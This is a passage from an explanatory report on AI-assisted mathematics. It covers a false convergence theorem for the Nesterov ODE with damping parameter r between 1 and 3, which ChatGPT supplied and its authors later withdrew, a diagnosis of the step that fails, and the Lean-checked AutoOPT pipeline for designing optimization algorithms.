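Kerger still chose the problem, wrote the prompt with its list of approaches, asked for the refinement and checked the proofs. Kerger also provides a formal proof of the first result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean check would have rejected GPT-5 Pro's unproved claim that F_z is bounded below. The stronger result at 1/√d relies on human checking, because the available Lean libraries lack much of the convex geometry its proof uses.

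## The false result in the first version

The first version of Jang and Ryu's paper, dated 27 October 2025, contained another convergence theorem. It covered the Nesterov ODE with damping parameter r between 1 and 3, where friction is weaker than in the model of NAG. ChatGPT supplied the argument, and Jang and Ryu accepted it. They withdrew the theorem in the revised version of January 2026.

### Weaker friction

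Ryu had discussed smaller values of r in the second part of the October thread on X. If r is small enough, the ball may never settle, and Ryu says ChatGPT built an example of this in one shot. The flat valley with r = 1/2, where the ball crosses the floor forever, is one such example.

That part was correct but not new. Cabot, Engler and Gadat (2007), in *On the Long Time Behavior of Second Order Differential Equations*, had already proved that convergence can fail for every r up to and including 1. On a flat floor the ball's speed falls as 1/t^r, and for r ≤ 1 the integral of 1/t^r is infinite, so the ball reaches the far wall however wide the floor is. For example, with r = 1, the ball that enters the flat valley's floor at time 10 with speed 0.1 has rolled ln(t/10) units by time t, so it hits the opposite wall, 2 units away, at about t = 74. Cabot and colleagues show that in one dimension,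 any ball that isn't at rest on the floor keeps rolling back and forth across the whole floor. They also show that convergence fails in higher dimensions, under a condition on how the walls meet the floor.

The integral is finite when r > 1. A ball that enters the floor at time T with speed v can then roll at most vT/(r − 1) further, which is 1 unit in the example if r = 2, so it may stop before it reaches the wall. According to the withdrawn theorem, the ball always converges in this range if the set of minimizers is bounded. When the set is bounded, f rises in every direction far from the floor, and friction keeps the ball's total energy from growing, so the ball stays within a bounded region. The condition replaces the missing general proof of boundedness.

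### The step that fails

Jang and Ryu have not said where their error was. The diagnosis below is this report's own, based on a reading of Theorem 4 in the first version.

It helps to see what the subtraction from the r = 3 proof gives when r is smaller. The energy function E_z may now grow, but t^(r−3)·E_z never increases, so E_z grows no faster than t^(3−r). With D again standing for the difference between the squared distances to two minimizers, a and b, subtracting E_b from E_a gives

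t·D' + (r − 1)D = 2(E_a − E_b)/(r − 1)

At r = 3, the right-hand side converges, and so does D. When r < 3, we know only that the right-hand side converges after division by t^(3−r). Solving the equation as before shows that D/t^(3−r) also converges. Because the ball stays in a bounded region, the limit must be zero, so D grows more slowly than t^(3−r).

Theorem 4 gets an estimate of this strength and then concludes that D itself tends to zero, which would force a and b to be the same point. This does not follow. Take r = 2 and suppose that D = sin(log t). This grows more slowly than t, because it never leaves the range from −1 to 1, but it has no limit. It equals 1 at about t = 5, −1 at t = 111 and 1 again at t = 2,576, and it goes on like this forever, with each turning point about 23 times later than the one before. It also passes the test that the equation sets: t·D' + D is cos(log t)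 + sin(log t), which tends to zero after division by t. So the estimate cannot rule out a ball that drifts ever more slowly back and forth between two minimizers. (Nobody has shown that a convex landscape exists in which a ball does this. The example refutes the step, and the theorem might still be true.)

When r is just below 3, the estimate adds no information. The ball stays in a bounded region, so D is bounded, and any bounded quantity grows more slowly than a positive power of t. At r = 3, however, the power is t⁰ = 1, and a quantity that is small compared with 1 does tend to zero. The inference that D tends to zero is therefore valid at r = 3, which may be why nobody questioned it just below 3.

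### The withdrawal

In the revised version, which appeared more than two months after the theorem was made public, Jang and Ryu write that they found an error that "fully invalidates the argument". They attribute it to their own failure to check the model's work carefully. They gave the range below 3 less scrutiny because it was not their main result, and the argument looked like a plausible extension of the proof for r = 3. They present the case as a warning that even experienced researchers can miss gaps in AI-generated mathematics.

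They had been more careful about boundedness, going back over it by hand. They put more effort into a step they knew was missing than into the step that looked finished.

The revised version calls the whole range from 1 up to 3 completely open, "with no known partial results". This is slightly overstated. Cabot and colleagues had settled r = 1, where convergence can fail. They also state that in one dimension the ball converges for every r above 1 if the slope of the walls grows at least in proportion to the distance from the floor, as it does in the flat valley. They left out the proof as too technical and promised to develop the result in a later paper.

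No later result seems to cover r between 1 and 3 in higher dimensions. Later work has instead applied the two-cluster-point argument to other problems. *Trajectory convergence and $o(t^{-2})$ rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) uses a version of it for problems with constraints, where the path has to settle on both a minimizer and the multipliers that enforce the constraints. The result includes r = 3, which earlier work on those problems had left out, but does not cover r below 3.

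### What the checking was worth

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* describes the human checking in stronger terms than Jang and Ryu did. Its short summary of their work says the human side "verified all proof details". It came out in December 2025, while the false theorem was still in Jang and Ryu's paper. The quoted claim is about the proof for NAG, which is correct, but it is not true of the first version as a whole.

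The two results make a fairly clean comparison because the same authors accepted arguments from the same model within days of each other. Ryu repeatedly checked the proof for r = 3, which was correct, while the incorrect argument for r below 3 got less attention. The authors had the same expertise in both cases, so expertise can't explain the difference.

The estimate that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect also depends on the authors noticing the errors. They would have counted any wrong argument they believed among the other 20%. Even the revised version, which includes a warning, presents a GPT-5 Pro reply as correct although it has a gap. The authors probably caught most of the model's errors, but the ones they missed were those that most resembled a valid proof.

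### Lean

On 30 October 2025, three days after the date of the first version, Ryu predicted on X that formal proof in Lean would become routine. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few axioms and theorems it has already accepted. For the kernel to accept Theorem 4, somebody would have had to prove that a quantity growing more slowly than t^(3−r) tends to zero, and no such proof exists because sin(log t) is a counterexample.

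Ryu did not change methods immediately. In the April 2026 paper on paths of infinite length, Ryu describes the human role as "simply to digest the proofs and modify the write-ups for clarity", and mentions no Lean proof. The central argument is short enough to check by hand. Close to the minimizer, f depends only on the distance to it, so the slope pulls the ball straight inwards and exerts no torque. Only friction reduces the ball's angular momentum, which falls exactly as 1/t³. The ball's distance to the minimizer shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log t/t². To have that much angular momentum at that distance, the ball must move sideways at a speed of at least a constant over t log t, and the integral of that speed over all time is infinite.

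### AutoOPT

By August 2026 Lean had become a standard part of the process. Ryu built AutoOPT with Heechang Kim of Seoul National University and Shuvomoy Das Gupta of Rice University. It is a set of tools and instructions that an AI agent uses to design optimization algorithms and prove guarantees for them. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* divides the work into four stages, and a person has to approve the output of each stage before the next one starts. The agents used only released models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a $200-a-month subscription.

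AutoOPT starts with a numerical search, for which the user specifies a class of functions, a number of steps N, a condition on the starting point and the quantity to make small. The class contains infinitely many functions, but an algorithm uses only the values and gradients at the points it visits, so its worst case can be described by a finite list of inequalities between those points and the minimizer. A suitable weighted sum of these inequalities proves a guarantee. AutoOPT searches for the step sizes and the weights together, so each solution is an algorithm with its own proof, but only for one value of N.

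In the second stage, a language model receives the tables of numbers and looks for formulas that work for every N. It then rewrites the algorithm in a compact form and turns the weights into a proof with an energy function, like the one for NAG. AutoOPT labels the results as candidates. In the third stage, the agent writes the candidate theorems and proofs as Lean code. Lean checks them, and a separate program called the comparator confirms exactly which statements the code proves and what it assumes. The researchers then compare the formal statements with those in the paper. In the fourth stage, people interpret the results and write them up.

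One of the paper's two case studies is an algorithm that makes the gradient small, whereas NAG's guarantee is about the function value. AutoOPT solved the design problem for N from 1 to 25, with global optimality certified only up to N = 5, and the language model found the general formula. If the starting point is at distance R from a minimizer, the squared length of the final gradient is at most about 47.27·L²R²/(N + 1)⁴. The best earlier guarantee was 64·L²R²/(N + 2)⁴. The new constant is the fourth power of the lemniscate constant, about 2.622, which is the ratio of perimeter to width for a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, as π is for a circle. Kim and colleagues call the method lemniscate acceleration.

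The other case study, ITEM-f, is for functions whose curvature is at least a positive number μ everywhere. Adrien Taylor and Yoel Drori had computed its step sizes numerically for up to five steps, and AutoOPT found formulas for any number of steps. After N steps, the gap to the minimum is at most 4(1 − √(μ/L))^(2N) times the starting gap. If μ is a tenth of L, ten steps reduce the gap to at most about 0.2% of what it was. The Lean code is 7,384 lines long for lemniscate acceleration and 7,985 for ITEM-f.

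AutoOPT would not have helped with the question about r below 3, because it designs algorithms with a guarantee after a fixed number of steps, and point convergence concerns the limit. Its Lean stage alone, however, would have been enough to reject the argument in Theorem 4.

Kim and colleagues explain that Lean has limits too. The formal theorem may be weaker than the one in the paper, or the code may contain a placeholder in place of a proof. The comparator guards against some of these problems, but in the lemniscate project its reference statements came from the same code as the proofs. For ITEM-f, the authors moved the statements into separate files that contain no proofs.

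They leave people to choose the problems, interpret the answers and explain them to others. They argue that correct new proofs are no longer scarce, so authors should consider whether a result is interesting enough to publish. They also want authors to label each claim as checked by a person, by Lean or by a language model, as resting on numerical evidence, or as a conjecture.

Side results still get less scrutiny in the paper by Kim and colleagues, but this time the reader knows which ones. They give a convergence guarantee for a continuous-time model of ITEM-f and remark that the table of step sizes for each algorithm has a mirror symmetry. They provide no detailed proof or Lean check for either claim, and suggest that anyone who wants these can run AutoOPT.
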